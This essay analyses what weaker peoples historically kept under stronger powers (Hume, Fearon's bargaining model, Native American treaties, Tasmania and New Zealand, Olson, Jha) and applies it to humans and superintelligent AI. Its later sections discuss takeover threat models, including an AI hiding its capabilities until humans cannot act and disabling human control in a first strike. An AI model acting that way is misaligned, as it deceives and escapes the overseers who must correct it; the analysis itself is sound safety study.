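# What weaker parties have kept under stronger powers, and what it suggests for humans and advanced AI

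## What counts as keeping something, and why the record is hard to read

Throughout recorded history, stronger groups have taken control of weaker ones through conquest, settlement, purchase, dynastic marriage and debt. Some of the weaker groups died out. Others lost their land and lived on as tenants or labourers, and a fair number kept their farms, their courts and even seats in the new rulers' councils. These cases interest people who study artificial intelligence, because many of those people expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all tasks. If it arrives, humans will share the world with something stronger than themselves, and the history of weaker groups is some of the only evidence about how that tends to go.

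In this report, the weaker party is the group that could not win an all-out contest with the other, however many members it has, and the stronger party is the one that could. Leverage is the weaker party's ability to make the stronger party worse off for mistreating it. Retention is what the weaker party still has after the stronger party takes control. It has four kinds: survival (its members live and raise children), property (they own land, goods or income and can use or sell them), self-government (they make and enforce rules for their own members) and influence (they have a say in the stronger party's decisions).

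A weaker party can keep some of these without the others. The United States census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and almost four million in 1860. They survived, and their numbers grew, under laws that let them own nothing and gave them no vote. When Montreal surrendered to the British in 1760, the terms let the French-speaking inhabitants keep their houses and farms, but they had very little influence because the oaths Britain required of officeholders shut Catholics out of public office until 1774. The Jews of Poland had a central council from the late sixteenth century that divided up the tax burden and settled disputes among their communities, but they had no seats in the Sejm, the parliament that set the tax. Scotland made roughly the opposite bargain in 1707, giving up its own parliament (though not its courts or its church) in return for 45 seats in the House of Commons.

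The Polish council also shows how one kind of retention can depend on another. In 1764 the Sejm decided to collect the tax in a different way and abolished the council. Its members had governed themselves for nearly two centuries, but they had no vote on whether they could continue.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the bleakest well-known account of what a weaker party can expect in "Of Justice", a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice he mainly means the rules about property and promises. He argues that these rules exist only because they are useful, and he tests the idea by changing the circumstances to see when the rules lapse. Nobody divides air into private lots, because there is plenty. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and nobody calls it a crime.

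Hume then imagines a species living among humans that is rational but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. Common humanity would oblige people to give these creatures "gentle usage", Hume thinks, but justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing against their masters' wishes: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." He reasons that people accept rules of property because everyone loses when the rules collapse. Here the stronger side would lose nothing, so the rules would serve no purpose.

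In terms of the four kinds of retention, Hume's creatures may keep their lives, because kindness is a real motive. They keep anything else only as long as the stronger party allows it. Anyone who hopes for more for a much weaker party has to show that it has some leverage, that kindness can protect it more than Hume thought, or that he was wrong about where justice comes from. Nearly every argument about humans and superintelligence relies on one of these claims.

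Hume's examples are less tidy than his thought experiment. He says animals plainly fit it. His second case is the European treatment of American Indians. He says only that the Europeans' great superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them. The Europeans then threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So in his only example of one human people ruling another, the powerless did not get gentle usage, the one thing they were supposed to get. His last case is women, who gain by dividing the stronger party without having to match its strength. He writes that men acting together have the force to keep women without property, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society.

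Ivana Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with a rough equality of power, which is the usual reading. But Hume's creatures are "incapable of all resistance", which is much more extreme than being unequal. Most of the weaker parties in history would fall outside justice if it required rough equality, but a great many would fall inside if it required only some ability to hurt back. In most of the historical cases, the weaker group would certainly have lost a war but could have inflicted substantial losses, and Hume doesn't discuss this middle ground in the passage.

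### Nussbaum's reply

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, traces how John Rawls took the rough-equality reading into *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the leading modern work on the subject. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He also adopts Hume's conditions for justice, including a balance of power in which nobody can dominate the rest, and he describes the choosers as able to cooperate fully over a whole life. So even though the choosers don't know their own places, people with severe mental disabilities have to wait until others have settled the basic institutions, and animals get "compassion and humanity" but no justice. David Gauthier, a stricter theorist of the social contract, says more bluntly that people with unusual disabilities are not party to the moral relationships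 that a contract creates.

Nussbaum thinks this result discredits the starting point. Setting out her alternative in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, she calls Hume's account of when justice makes sense "too narrow". She argues that love, compassion and the love of justice itself hold people together, alongside advantage. In her view, a needy creature's dignity can justify a claim to support without any bargain.

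The lectures grew into her book *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), and the university teaching notes *Martha Nussbaum, Frontiers of Justice, Ch 6* outline a further argument from its chapter on animals. She argues that contract theories confuse the question of who writes the principles of justice with the question of whom they are written for. The principles might still protect a creature that could never help write them. This protection differs from Hume's gentle usage because compassion responds to suffering, whatever its cause, while justice gives the creature an entitlement that it is wrong to violate.

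This claim is about what the strong owe, but what they actually do is more pressing for a weaker party, and Nussbaum offers evidence on that. In 1892 the highest court of Massachusetts let the Cambridge public schools turn away a boy with a mental disability because his appearance and behaviour disturbed the other children. In 1972 federal courts in Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia ruled in favour of such children, and the District of Columbia court refused to accept the expense of educating them as an excuse. Congress turned that ruling into a national law in 1975, which gave enforceable rights to children who had no leverage.

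It is a good counterexample to the claim that such a thing never happens, but it is harder to say how widely it applies. The children's parents could vote, hire lawyers and sue, and the legislators were deciding about members of their own families and their own species. A weaker party without relatives among the strong would be in a worse position. Nussbaum herself concedes in *The Moral Status of Animals* that sympathy is malleable and that people's interest in their own comforts easily corrupts it.

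### Why the record misleads in both directions

History could in principle show how often the strong behave as Hume expected, but the cases that are easiest to find are a biased sample, and the bias depends on who collects them.

Someone looking for arrangements that protected a weaker party will study treaties, charters, autonomous regions and court judgments. All of these require a group that lasted long enough to sign something, and usually descendants who kept the document and argued from it. Colonists destroyed Aboriginal Tasmanian society within a few decades and left no treaty with it to study. Suppose a hundred weak peoples meet stronger neighbours. Sixty are destroyed within a generation and leave no agreement. Forty sign treaties, and thirty of those treaties hold. A student of treaties will report that three in four worked, even though only three in ten of the peoples had a treaty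 that held.

Collecting takeovers produces the opposite error. In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a catalogue of historical precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong. The part on unequal power covers the conquests of Mexico and Peru, the Normans in England, Portugal's forts around the Indian Ocean, the partition of Africa, the East India Company and the Manchu conquest of China, along with rats on oceanic islands and Sam Altman's return to OpenAI five days after its board dismissed him. Miller wants to show that worries about AI extend patterns that have already caused serious harm. A list of harms is a reasonable way to do that and to rebut the claim that such things do not happen.

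The historical record can't show how often stronger powers take over weaker ones, because it mostly leaves out cases where they could have but didn't. Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868 and has since outlasted Austria-Hungary and the Third Reich, both of which bordered it and could easily have taken it. Cases like this are probably common, but they leave little trace in histories of conquest. The record also counts each takeover as one conquest, even when the losers kept very different things. The Manchus tied much of the Chinese elite to their new dynasty, while the Normans pushed most of the English elite aside.

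Both collectors miss some outcomes. A people can disappear because a stronger one killed its members, or because its members' grandchildren married out, moved to the city and stopped speaking the language. The people is gone either way, but these outcomes are very different for the individuals, and old sources often do not reveal which one happened.

### An early attempt at base rates

The obvious remedy is to count whole classes of cases, including failures and non-events. Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) was an early attempt to do this for AI, using reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds a set of past events that the new event plausibly belongs to, works out how often the outcome of interest followed, and uses that frequency as a first estimate before adjusting for what is special about the new case. The new event here is the arrival of superhuman artificial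 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses humans in all areas. Freitas-Groff looked at two outcomes, human extinction and the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control.

The exercise uses six comparison classes. The figures below are its weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Comparison class | Human extinction | AI control of human resources |
|---|---|---|
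| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | no estimate |
| Governments and corporations | no estimate | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in cars, drugs and other products | 2.3% | no estimate |

Depending on how the classes are combined, the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. The chance that humans lose a large part of the resources they control ranges from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. Freitas-Groff highlights this gap as the distinctive result: on these priors, humans are much more likely to suffer such a loss than to die out. This fits human history, in which weaker parties have had some of the four kinds of retention without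 the others, and a forecast of extinction alone would leave out the more likely loss.

The ranges are wide, even within a single class, because the estimates depend so much on judgement. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. Taken directly, that implies a 50 percent chance that a newly intelligent species wipes out any given large species it meets. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell they have driven nothing to extinction. Averaging over the eight species of great ape lowers the figure to about 6 percent, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to about 0.1 percent. The same fossil record therefore gives estimates that differ by a factor of 450, depending on which group humans are taken to represent.

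How to account for speed is another judgement call, because humans took thousands of years to do this damage and an AI might act much faster. The exercise gives half the weight to calendar time and half to a count of computations. Fifty years is almost nothing in calendar time, but by the count of computations, fifty years of advanced AI amounts to all of human history so far.

Critics of this kind of forecasting call it "reference-class tennis", because each side can pick the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread is itself informative, and that the exercise at least shows what a high or low estimate depends on. Here it depends largely on how much weight a person gives to what humans did to other species. The more weight they give it, the more worried about AI they should be. The reply seems right, but it leaves open the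 narrower question of whether humans would be to AI what mammoths were to hunters.

Freitas-Groff presents the numbers as rough, and they deserve only light use. The 31 percent average for AI's share of the economy looks like a mistake, because it is below 34 percent, the lowest figure that supposedly went into it. The bottom of the 16-to-26 range is therefore probably a little low. The row for AI's share also relies on automation forecasts from 2017 and early 2023, which are very old for this field.

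A larger gap is that the base rates include mammoths, island birds, corporations and recalled cars, but no human group that lived under a stronger human group. Freitas-Groff considered counting indigenous peoples who have vanished, using a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will disappear, but decided against it because much of that loss is absorption or assimilation and does not resemble extinction. This is fair enough for a forecast of extinction, but it leaves out groups that, unlike the animals, could negotiate, sign agreements, work for wages, sue, and play one enemy off against another.

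### Where humans stand in December 2026

Humans can still do all of these things, and they are in an unusually good position because they can write the rules before they become the weaker party. Few weaker parties in history had that chance. Humans still own the companies, the data centres and the land, and human legislatures and courts still make and apply the law. But AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. In November 2026 they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for well over a century. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same month that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured largely on software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The methods for making sure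 that such systems share their makers' goals remain imperfect, so misaligned AI, whose goals differ from the intended ones, is a real possibility.

The historical cases suggest nine things that can protect a weaker party: the power to inflict heavy losses on a conqueror, usefulness to the strong, rivalry among the strong and guarantees from outsiders, treaties and courts, terms agreed before power changes hands, property law that the strong also depend on, a say in government, moral concern, and land set aside as a reserve.

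## The power to make conquest costly

A group that would certainly lose a war can still gain from being able to fight one, because the winner would also lose soldiers, money and time. If the stronger party would lose more from conquest than it would gain, it does better to leave its neighbour alone or buy the part it most wants. How much the weaker party keeps then depends on how much damage it could do.

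### How the cost of war sets the terms

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) begins *Rationalist Explanations for War* with the puzzle of why wars happen at all. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over, and by then both have lost lives and money. Both would have been better off agreeing to that division at the start. In his example, two players can split $100 between them, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average ($50 less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

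The reasoning also works when the sides are very unequal. Suppose some land is worth 100 to both, and the stronger party would win a war with probability 0.9 but would lose 15 by fighting. On average, fighting gives it 90 − 15 = 75, so it will accept any deal that gives it at least 75, and the weaker party can keep up to 25. Of that 25, 10 comes from the weaker party's chance of winning and 15 from the damage it can do. It could bargain for the 15 even if it had no chance of winning. In general, the weaker party can keep at most (1 − p)V + c, where V is the value of the land, p is the probability that the stronger party wins, and c is what the stronger party would lose by fighting.

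Now suppose the stronger party wins with probability 0.99 and loses only 2 by fighting. Fighting then gives it 97, so the weaker party can keep at most 3. The limiting case is Hume's imaginary creatures, who are too weak to make anyone feel their resentment. They have no chance of winning and can do no damage, so they can't bargain for any share.

These figures are ceilings. The weaker party also has a floor, which is what it would get by fighting. In the first case, that is 10 minus its losses, so if it would lose 8 in a war, it would settle for as little as 2. The deal could fall anywhere between 2 and 25, depending on who bargains better. The share of the land's value that the weaker party can keep may also fall without either side becoming stronger. If prospectors find gold and the land's value rises to 300, the weaker party's ceiling rises to 45, but that is only 15 percent of the land's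 value, down from 25 percent.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide what they want or compensate each other with money. He finds all three assumptions fairly mild, so something else has to explain why wars happen. One of his two main answers is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

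A weaker party has particular trouble convincing a stronger one that it will fight hard, since any group that fears conquest will say it is ready to fight to the last. Fearon suggests that small groups such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought losing wars against much larger powers partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

### Why the terms do not last

Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep it. The two sets of numbers above illustrate this if they describe the same two parties at different times. In the first period they sign a treaty that leaves the weaker party with 25. Then the stronger party's odds improve to 0.99 and its costs fall to 2. The treaty still gives it 75, but a war would now give it 97, so it reopens the treaty and the weaker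 party keeps at most 3. The leaders who signed may have been sincere, but both sides can foresee this when they sign, so a sensible weaker party will treat the promise of 25 as worth only a few years of 25 followed by at most 3.

Even knowing this, a party that is already weak will usually accept a shrinking share rather than fight before the shift. Suppose the land yields its 100 over many years, and the shift comes after the first year, which yields 5. If the weaker party waits, it can get at most all 5 this year and a total of about 3 afterwards, or about 8 altogether. If it fights now, it has a one in ten chance of winning everything, which is worth 10 minus its losses. Fighting is better only if it would lose less than about 2 in the war, which is very unlikely.

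Fighting early is most tempting for a party that still has a good chance of winning but will soon lose that chance. If its odds today are even, fighting now is worth 50 minus its losses and waiting is worth 8, so it should fight unless its losses would exceed 42.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, not necessarily an attack. This problem can arise even when the rival is neither greedy nor deceitful and the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. He adds that the rising side may want to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength, if it can, because doing so can keep the declining side from attacking.

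A concession can also cause the shift. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The American Indian nations faced this problem over and over, because each piece of land they sold brought the settlers closer to the next one.

### Buying land and seizing it in the United States

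Native Americans' dealings with the United States are a good test of the model because they lasted more than a century and left hundreds of written agreements. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) treated each land dispute as a choice between negotiating and fighting, and compared the numbers of treaties and battles. *The War-Treaty Ratio*, a post by the magazine Reason, quotes a newspaper column on their results. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties stopped. A summary on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, also called *Raid or Trade?*, dates the shift from treaties to battles earlier, to about 1830.

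Their explanation depends largely on who bore the burden of fighting. In the early decades, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves or call on the local militia, so they had good reason to try to buy it peacefully. The federal government was also reluctant to fight for the land. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a few intruders on Indian land could start a war that would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and said he would rather send troops against the intruders.

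A standing army changed this. *Reason* dates it to the war with Mexico in the 1840s, and *The American Conservative* to the years after the Civil War. The disagreement may not matter much, since the army grew on both occasions. With soldiers already on the payroll, one more campaign cost little, and officers needed campaigns to win promotion. Settlers learned to lobby Washington to take land for them. The Plains had a second cause. Nations there moved with the bison herds, which made it harder to establish who owned a piece of land, and so harder to buy it.

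Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear its costs, but they are central here. The c in the model has to be the cost to the people who decide whether to fight. If that cost shifts to someone else, a weaker party can lose most of its leverage, even if it fights as well as ever and the total cost is the same.

The count of treaties and battles is a rough measure of how the Indian nations fared. Treaties stopped partly because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, and the government went on acquiring Indian land by statute and executive order. More basically, a peaceful sale can be a terrible deal. In Fearon's model, both sides should prefer a treaty to a war however lopsided their power is, but the weaker side gets worse terms. The Independent Institute, a think tank, estimates that the government had paid about $800 million for Indian land by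 the twentieth century, though that total alone doesn't show whether the price was fair. In *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military superiority to push prices down.

In *U.S. treaty making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling digitised almost 600 treaties and agreements signed between 1784 and 1911 and used statistical methods to score how similar their wording was. The agreements differed mainly along one dimension, from mild to harsh in the land and resources that a nation had to give up. He placed each agreement on that scale, with the help of well-known mild and harsh examples, and tracked the average over time.

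Historians had often treated 1871 as the turning point, because the president then lost the power to make treaties with American Indian nations and the House of Representatives gained a say. Spirling found that the 1871 change made little difference. His summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), dates the turning point to the 1820s, when the United States became able to drive much harder bargains with the weakening nations.

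Treaty terms worsened in the 1820s, when treaties still far outnumbered battles and fighting had not yet become common. Someone who watched only for violence would have missed the change. This fits the model, which predicts that the weaker party will sign a worse treaty if the stronger party's odds and costs improve and both sides know it.

Spirling's scale measures the wording of agreements, so it doesn't show how many acres changed hands, what they were worth or whether anyone kept the promises. As the balance of power shifted, the settler population was also growing fast and cotton was making southern land more valuable. These changes would have lowered the share the nations could keep even if the odds of war had stayed the same. Spirling tested only one reform, and it came fifty years after the balance had shifted, so it is weak evidence for his conclusion that particular institutions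 make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

Breaking a deal with one weaker party can make others distrust the stronger power and fight it. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes this argument in the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He contrasts Jefferson's policy with that of Andrew Jackson, the president who backed the removal of the Cherokee and others from the South in the 1830s. Jefferson wanted to put some pressure on the Indians to trade most of their land for ploughs and training, and then recognise their borders around the rest. Assadi thinks this would have worked out well, but that the nations further west learned from Jackson's seizures that they could not trust the United States and had better fight.

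Assadi may be right that removal made later wars more likely. But the United States won those wars with losses it was willing to accept, and Assadi doesn't estimate how much the lost trust hurt it. His preferred alternative is not very comforting either. By his account, Jefferson reckoned that the Indians could farm on perhaps a tenth of their land, which would have freed the rest for settlers. Assadi calls this economically rational, though he doesn't call it just.

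### Tasmania and New Zealand

Britain colonised Tasmania and New Zealand within forty years of each other and met very different resistance. When the British arrived in Tasmania in 1803, several thousand Aboriginal people lived there in small bands. They killed about 200 colonists in a war that peaked in the late 1820s, and frightened the rest. In response, the governor, George Arthur, sent a line of more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the settled districts in 1830 to drive the Aboriginal people out, but it captured only two of them.

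So even a few hundred fighters with spears had enough leverage to get an offer. Arthur's agent, George Augustus Robinson, went from band to band and persuaded most of the survivors, about 200 people, to move to Flinders Island off the north-east coast. Nobody wrote a treaty. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, arguing that they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it. By then they had no means of hurting anyone, so the government had no need to keep its side. Only 47 were still alive on the island the following year. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands.

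In New Zealand the British met perhaps 80,000 Māori, who had fought each other with muskets for a generation and learned to build forts whose trenches and shelters could withstand artillery. At Ōhaeawai in 1845 a British assault on one of these forts failed with about forty dead, and the governor ended that war the next year without taking any land. The British needed more than 10,000 soldiers to conquer the Waikato region in 1863 and 1864, and even then some 230 defenders at Gate Pā repelled a force of about 1,700. The government then confiscated over a million hectares, but its army stopped at the edge of what colonists called the King Country, where the followers of the Māori King governed themselves until the 1880s. The government had to negotiate with them before it could run a railway through.

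Māori therefore kept far more than the Tasmanians did, but eventually lost most of it. They held about four fifths of the North Island in 1860 and roughly two fifths by 1890. Much of the loss came through purchases and the courts, after the fighting had died down. Their military strength delayed their losses by a few decades and won them better terms and a period of self-government in one large district.

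The comparison cannot isolate the effect of leverage, because so much else differed, and some of those differences were themselves sources of leverage. Māori were far more numerous, could buy guns, and grew enough food to keep men fighting. They also had chiefs who could sign an agreement with the British. Assadi emphasizes this last point, saying that the Tasmanians had no tribal government that could negotiate. That is only partly true, given Robinson's travels, but nobody could have signed for the whole island.

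Other differences were unrelated to the ability to fight. Disease killed a large share of both peoples, and a population of a few thousand was much less able to survive such losses than one of 80,000. Public opinion had also changed by 1840, when Britain signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs. Officials in London knew by then what had happened in Tasmania, and some were determined not to repeat it.

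### How often the weak win wars

In all the cases so far, the weaker party eventually lost, but weaker parties sometimes win. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, opens with the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali leaned on the ropes, let George Foreman tire himself out punching, and then knocked him down. He argues that a weak side can do something similar by choosing a strategy, such as guerrilla warfare, that makes the strong side's power useless. In the book that followed, he counted 200 conflicts between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was roughly ten times as powerful as the other. The weak side won 28.5 percent of them. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence, *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), gives his figures by half-century.

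| Period | Conflicts | Won by the weak side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

By the late twentieth century the weak side was winning slightly more than half of these wars, despite the odds against it. It usually won because the strong side gave up on what it went to war for, and rarely by beating the other army. North Vietnam won without ever threatening Washington, and France had the upper hand militarily in Algeria when it decided to leave in 1962. The strong side gave up because it was losing more by fighting than the country was worth to it. The outcome therefore depended on Fearon's c and hardly at all on p.

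This kind of victory is easier against an opponent that has somewhere else to go. Many of the weaker side's wins after 1950 were against colonial powers and other distant states, which could withdraw and carry on much as before. Settlers with farms and children in the country have far more to lose by leaving, as the Indigenous nations of North America found.

The percentages also cover only the wars that took place. A weak party with no hope of winning would usually give way without fighting, so the typical weak group's chances are probably worse than these percentages. The sample is also small, at 43 conflicts per half-century, and a few different outcomes would move the last row back below half.

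### What humans could withhold or destroy

Humans still have a great deal of leverage over AI systems, because those systems run on things that people make, maintain and control. The quickest way to use it is to cut the electricity. Operators can shut down a data centre in minutes if they know which one to shut down and can get to it. This becomes harder as AI spreads across many sites and countries, some of them with their own generators. Withholding chips works more slowly. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, using equipment that very few firms can build. Without replacements, a computing system would gradually fail, though its existing chips would keep running for years. This leverage disappears once AI systems can run the factories themselves.

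This leverage depends on physical labour, which people still supply at nearly every stage of the AI supply chain, from mining copper to replacing broken servers. Capable robots would erode it and also weaken the other kinds of leverage. Legal authority, by contrast, works only through others. A court can order a company to switch off a model or freeze its accounts, but someone has to carry out the order. If AI systems come to run the banks, the police databases and the power grid, enforcing an order against them will depend on their cooperation.

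Dependence on AI also weakens a human threat to turn it off. If hospitals and food deliveries need AI to function, a shutdown would hurt people badly, and an AI system would know that. In the model, this harm is the weaker party's own cost of war. It doesn't change the most humans could get, but it lowers the least they would accept, so a good bargainer could get them to settle for less.

All of this assumes that humans can act together. If only one government cuts the power to its data centres, the work may just move abroad.

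In the AXRP interview, however, Assadi notes that groups which lose wars often do a lot of damage first, and the host, Daniel Filan, adds that the more valuable things AI systems have, the more there is for humans to destroy. In the model, even a small capacity for damage could be enough to deter a war. Suppose everything humans own is worth 100 to a society of AI systems whose total wealth is 10,000. If humans could destroy 1 percent of that wealth before losing, the AI systems would lose 100 in a war, so they would gain nothing from it even if they were certain to win. A very rich stronger party might therefore leave humans alone because what they have isn't worth the losses. Filan also objects that AI systems might be much better at security. If they could hold the damage to a hundredth of a percent, they would lose only 1, and humans could keep at most 1.

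The record of weak sides winning by outlasting an occupier is less encouraging for humans resisting AI. AI systems would be closer to settlers than to a colonial army, because they would have no distant home to withdraw to and, at least at first, would depend on the same land, power stations and networks as the people resisting them.

The greater difficulty is that human leverage will probably shrink, and both sides can foresee this. Humans are still the stronger party and could win a contest with any existing AI system. Fearon's logic of early war applies most strongly to a party in this position, with good odds now and poor ones later. It gives humans a reason to restrict or shut down AI systems that have done nothing wrong, because no promise those systems make today would bind them once they were stronger. An AI system with goals of its own could follow the same reasoning and might hide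 how capable it was until humans could no longer act, much as Japan concealed its strength before 1904.

A large advantage from striking first would make peace harder to keep. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If surprise improves a side's odds by more than the combined costs of the war, no peaceful bargain between them is stable. Humans and an AI would be close to this situation if the AI could disable human control in a single attack and humans could switch it off without warning.

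The same foresight can produce early deals. Humans have the most to offer while they are still strong, and an AI system that expects them to act against it may do better by accepting limits on its own power, which is Fearon's solution to the commitment problem. Writing a deal that lasts after the balance of power shifts is a separate and harder problem. The American frontier also offers an awkward parallel. Jefferson could see that the settlers were starting wars whose burden would fall on everyone else, but he couldn't stop them. AI companies similarly gain a lot from each advance in capability, while everyone loses leverage.

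The danger of early war depends heavily on how fast power shifts. In the earlier example, the opponent's chances of winning were going to jump from 50 to 99 percent within a year, so the declining party had a strong reason to fight at once. If those chances rose only to 51 percent, waiting would give the declining party this year's 5 plus a 49 percent chance at the remaining 95, or almost 52 in total. Fighting now would give it an expected 50, and a war would do about as much damage in either year, so it would do better to wait. If the odds kept moving by a point a year, waiting would look better than fighting every year, and after half a century the declining party would have only 3 left.

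## Being useful to the stronger party

A weaker party that can't hurt anyone may still make something the stronger party wants. Conquerors have usually needed people to grow food, work mines and pay taxes, and a conqueror who kills or ruins those people loses what they would have produced. A weaker party can have this kind of protection without fighting and without the stronger party being kind, but it lasts only while the stronger party wants what the weaker party produces and has no cheaper way to get it.

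### When taxing beats seizing

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) why a ruler can gain by taking only part of what its subjects produce. He had read about villagers in 1920s China who preferred a settled warlord, who taxed them heavily all the time, to roving bandits, who robbed them only now and then. Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out will collect from the same people next year, so he gains by leaving them their seed corn, and even by keeping order and mending the roads. Olson called a ruler's stake in its subjects' future output an encompassing interest. A ruler with this interest still takes whatever share brings in the most over time, which may leave its subjects very poor.

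The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, reduces this to a simple condition. He imagines a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare and that humans can neither punish nor escape. It wants the zinc that humans produce so that it can make paperclips. It can seize everything now and gain S, but people will have little reason to produce more, and it will collect only s in each later year. Or it can take a smaller amount, T, every year and leave people enough to keep working. Its patience, d, is the value it puts today on one unit of income next year, and lies between 0 and 1.

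Taxing forever is worth T + dT + d²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − d). Seizing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + ds/(1 − d). The AI does at least as well by taxing if

T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives T ≥ S − dS + ds, and rearranging gives

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose this year's output is worth 100, the tax is 40, and the AI would get only 10 a year after a seizure. By seizing all the output, the AI would gain an extra 60 this year but lose 30 in every later year. The condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so the AI will tax if its patience, d, is at least 0.67. That is not very demanding, since a ruler with a discount rate as high as 50 percent a year would still tax.

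So a useful group is safest when its ruler is patient and when seizing its property would bring in much less than its continued work. Economists have tested both claims against historical data.

### Traders whom nobody could replace

Trading minorities are useful to their neighbours almost by definition, but mobs and governments have repeatedly attacked them, including Jews in Europe and Chinese in Indonesia. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, the political economist Saumitra Jha (2013) asks why some of these minorities lived in peace. In his model, locals share a town with outsiders who can leave more easily. If the two groups compete, a strong local who attacks an outsider gets the victim's property and may drive away a rival. If the outsiders instead supply something the locals need, driving them out cuts off the supply.

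In this model, peace requires that outsiders be useful and that locals be unable to seize or copy the source of that usefulness, which rules out shops, machines, land and many craft skills. Some of the profits must also reach the locals, or the outsiders' wealth becomes a temptation in hard times.

Muslim traders in India's medieval ports met all these conditions. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth they dominated the sea trade with the Middle East, largely because the pilgrimage to Mecca was also an enormous cloth market that was closed to Hindus. Hindus could not steal a trading network, and building a rival one would have cost far too much. On land, however, they could copy Muslim trade by carrying goods in short relays. Any Muslim could join the sea trade by following the pilgrims, so the traders competed with each other, and their Hindu customers and suppliers got better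 prices.

Jha used records of Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 to compare 59 towns that had been medieval ports with other towns. About 10 percent of the former ports had at least one riot, against about 40 percent of the other towns. After adjusting for geography and medieval history, he found that the ports had roughly a fifth as many riots as similar towns, and that they still had fewer than half as many between 1950 and 1995. The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which would normally suggest more violence. Towns where the Mughal emperors had set up mints, and where Hindus and Muslims probably competed for wealthy patrons, had about twice as many riots as similar towns.

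Muslim traders may simply have picked towns that were already tolerant. Jha checks this by looking at natural harbours. Medieval ships needed shelter from monsoon storms, so about four fifths of the ports stood at natural harbours, which have no obvious connection with how tolerant a town was. The towns that became ports because of their harbours seem to have been about as peaceful as the other ports, but most of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out that being a port had no effect. Jha also finds that 13 ports that later silted up had about as little violence as the others, so continuing trade wasn't what kept them peaceful.

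The timing is surprising, because Europeans had broken the Muslims' hold on the sea trade long before 1850. Jha thinks the trade left behind habits and organisations that continued to keep the peace. In the port of Surat, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community with a strong central leadership, have tended to work in trades that many Hindus avoid, and they pay for clinics that treat everyone. Ahmedabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar share of Muslims, but it grew up around a Muslim court. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, more than 324 people died in Ahmedabad during 24 days of violence, while Surat had a reputation for peace.

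If Jha is right, a group can remain protected after it stops being useful, provided the two sides have had a long time to build arrangements around its usefulness. The Hindus and Muslims of the ports had most of a thousand years. Even so, most of the ports had suffered at least one riot by 1995, and we can't infer from a lack of riots how much property or influence Muslims kept.

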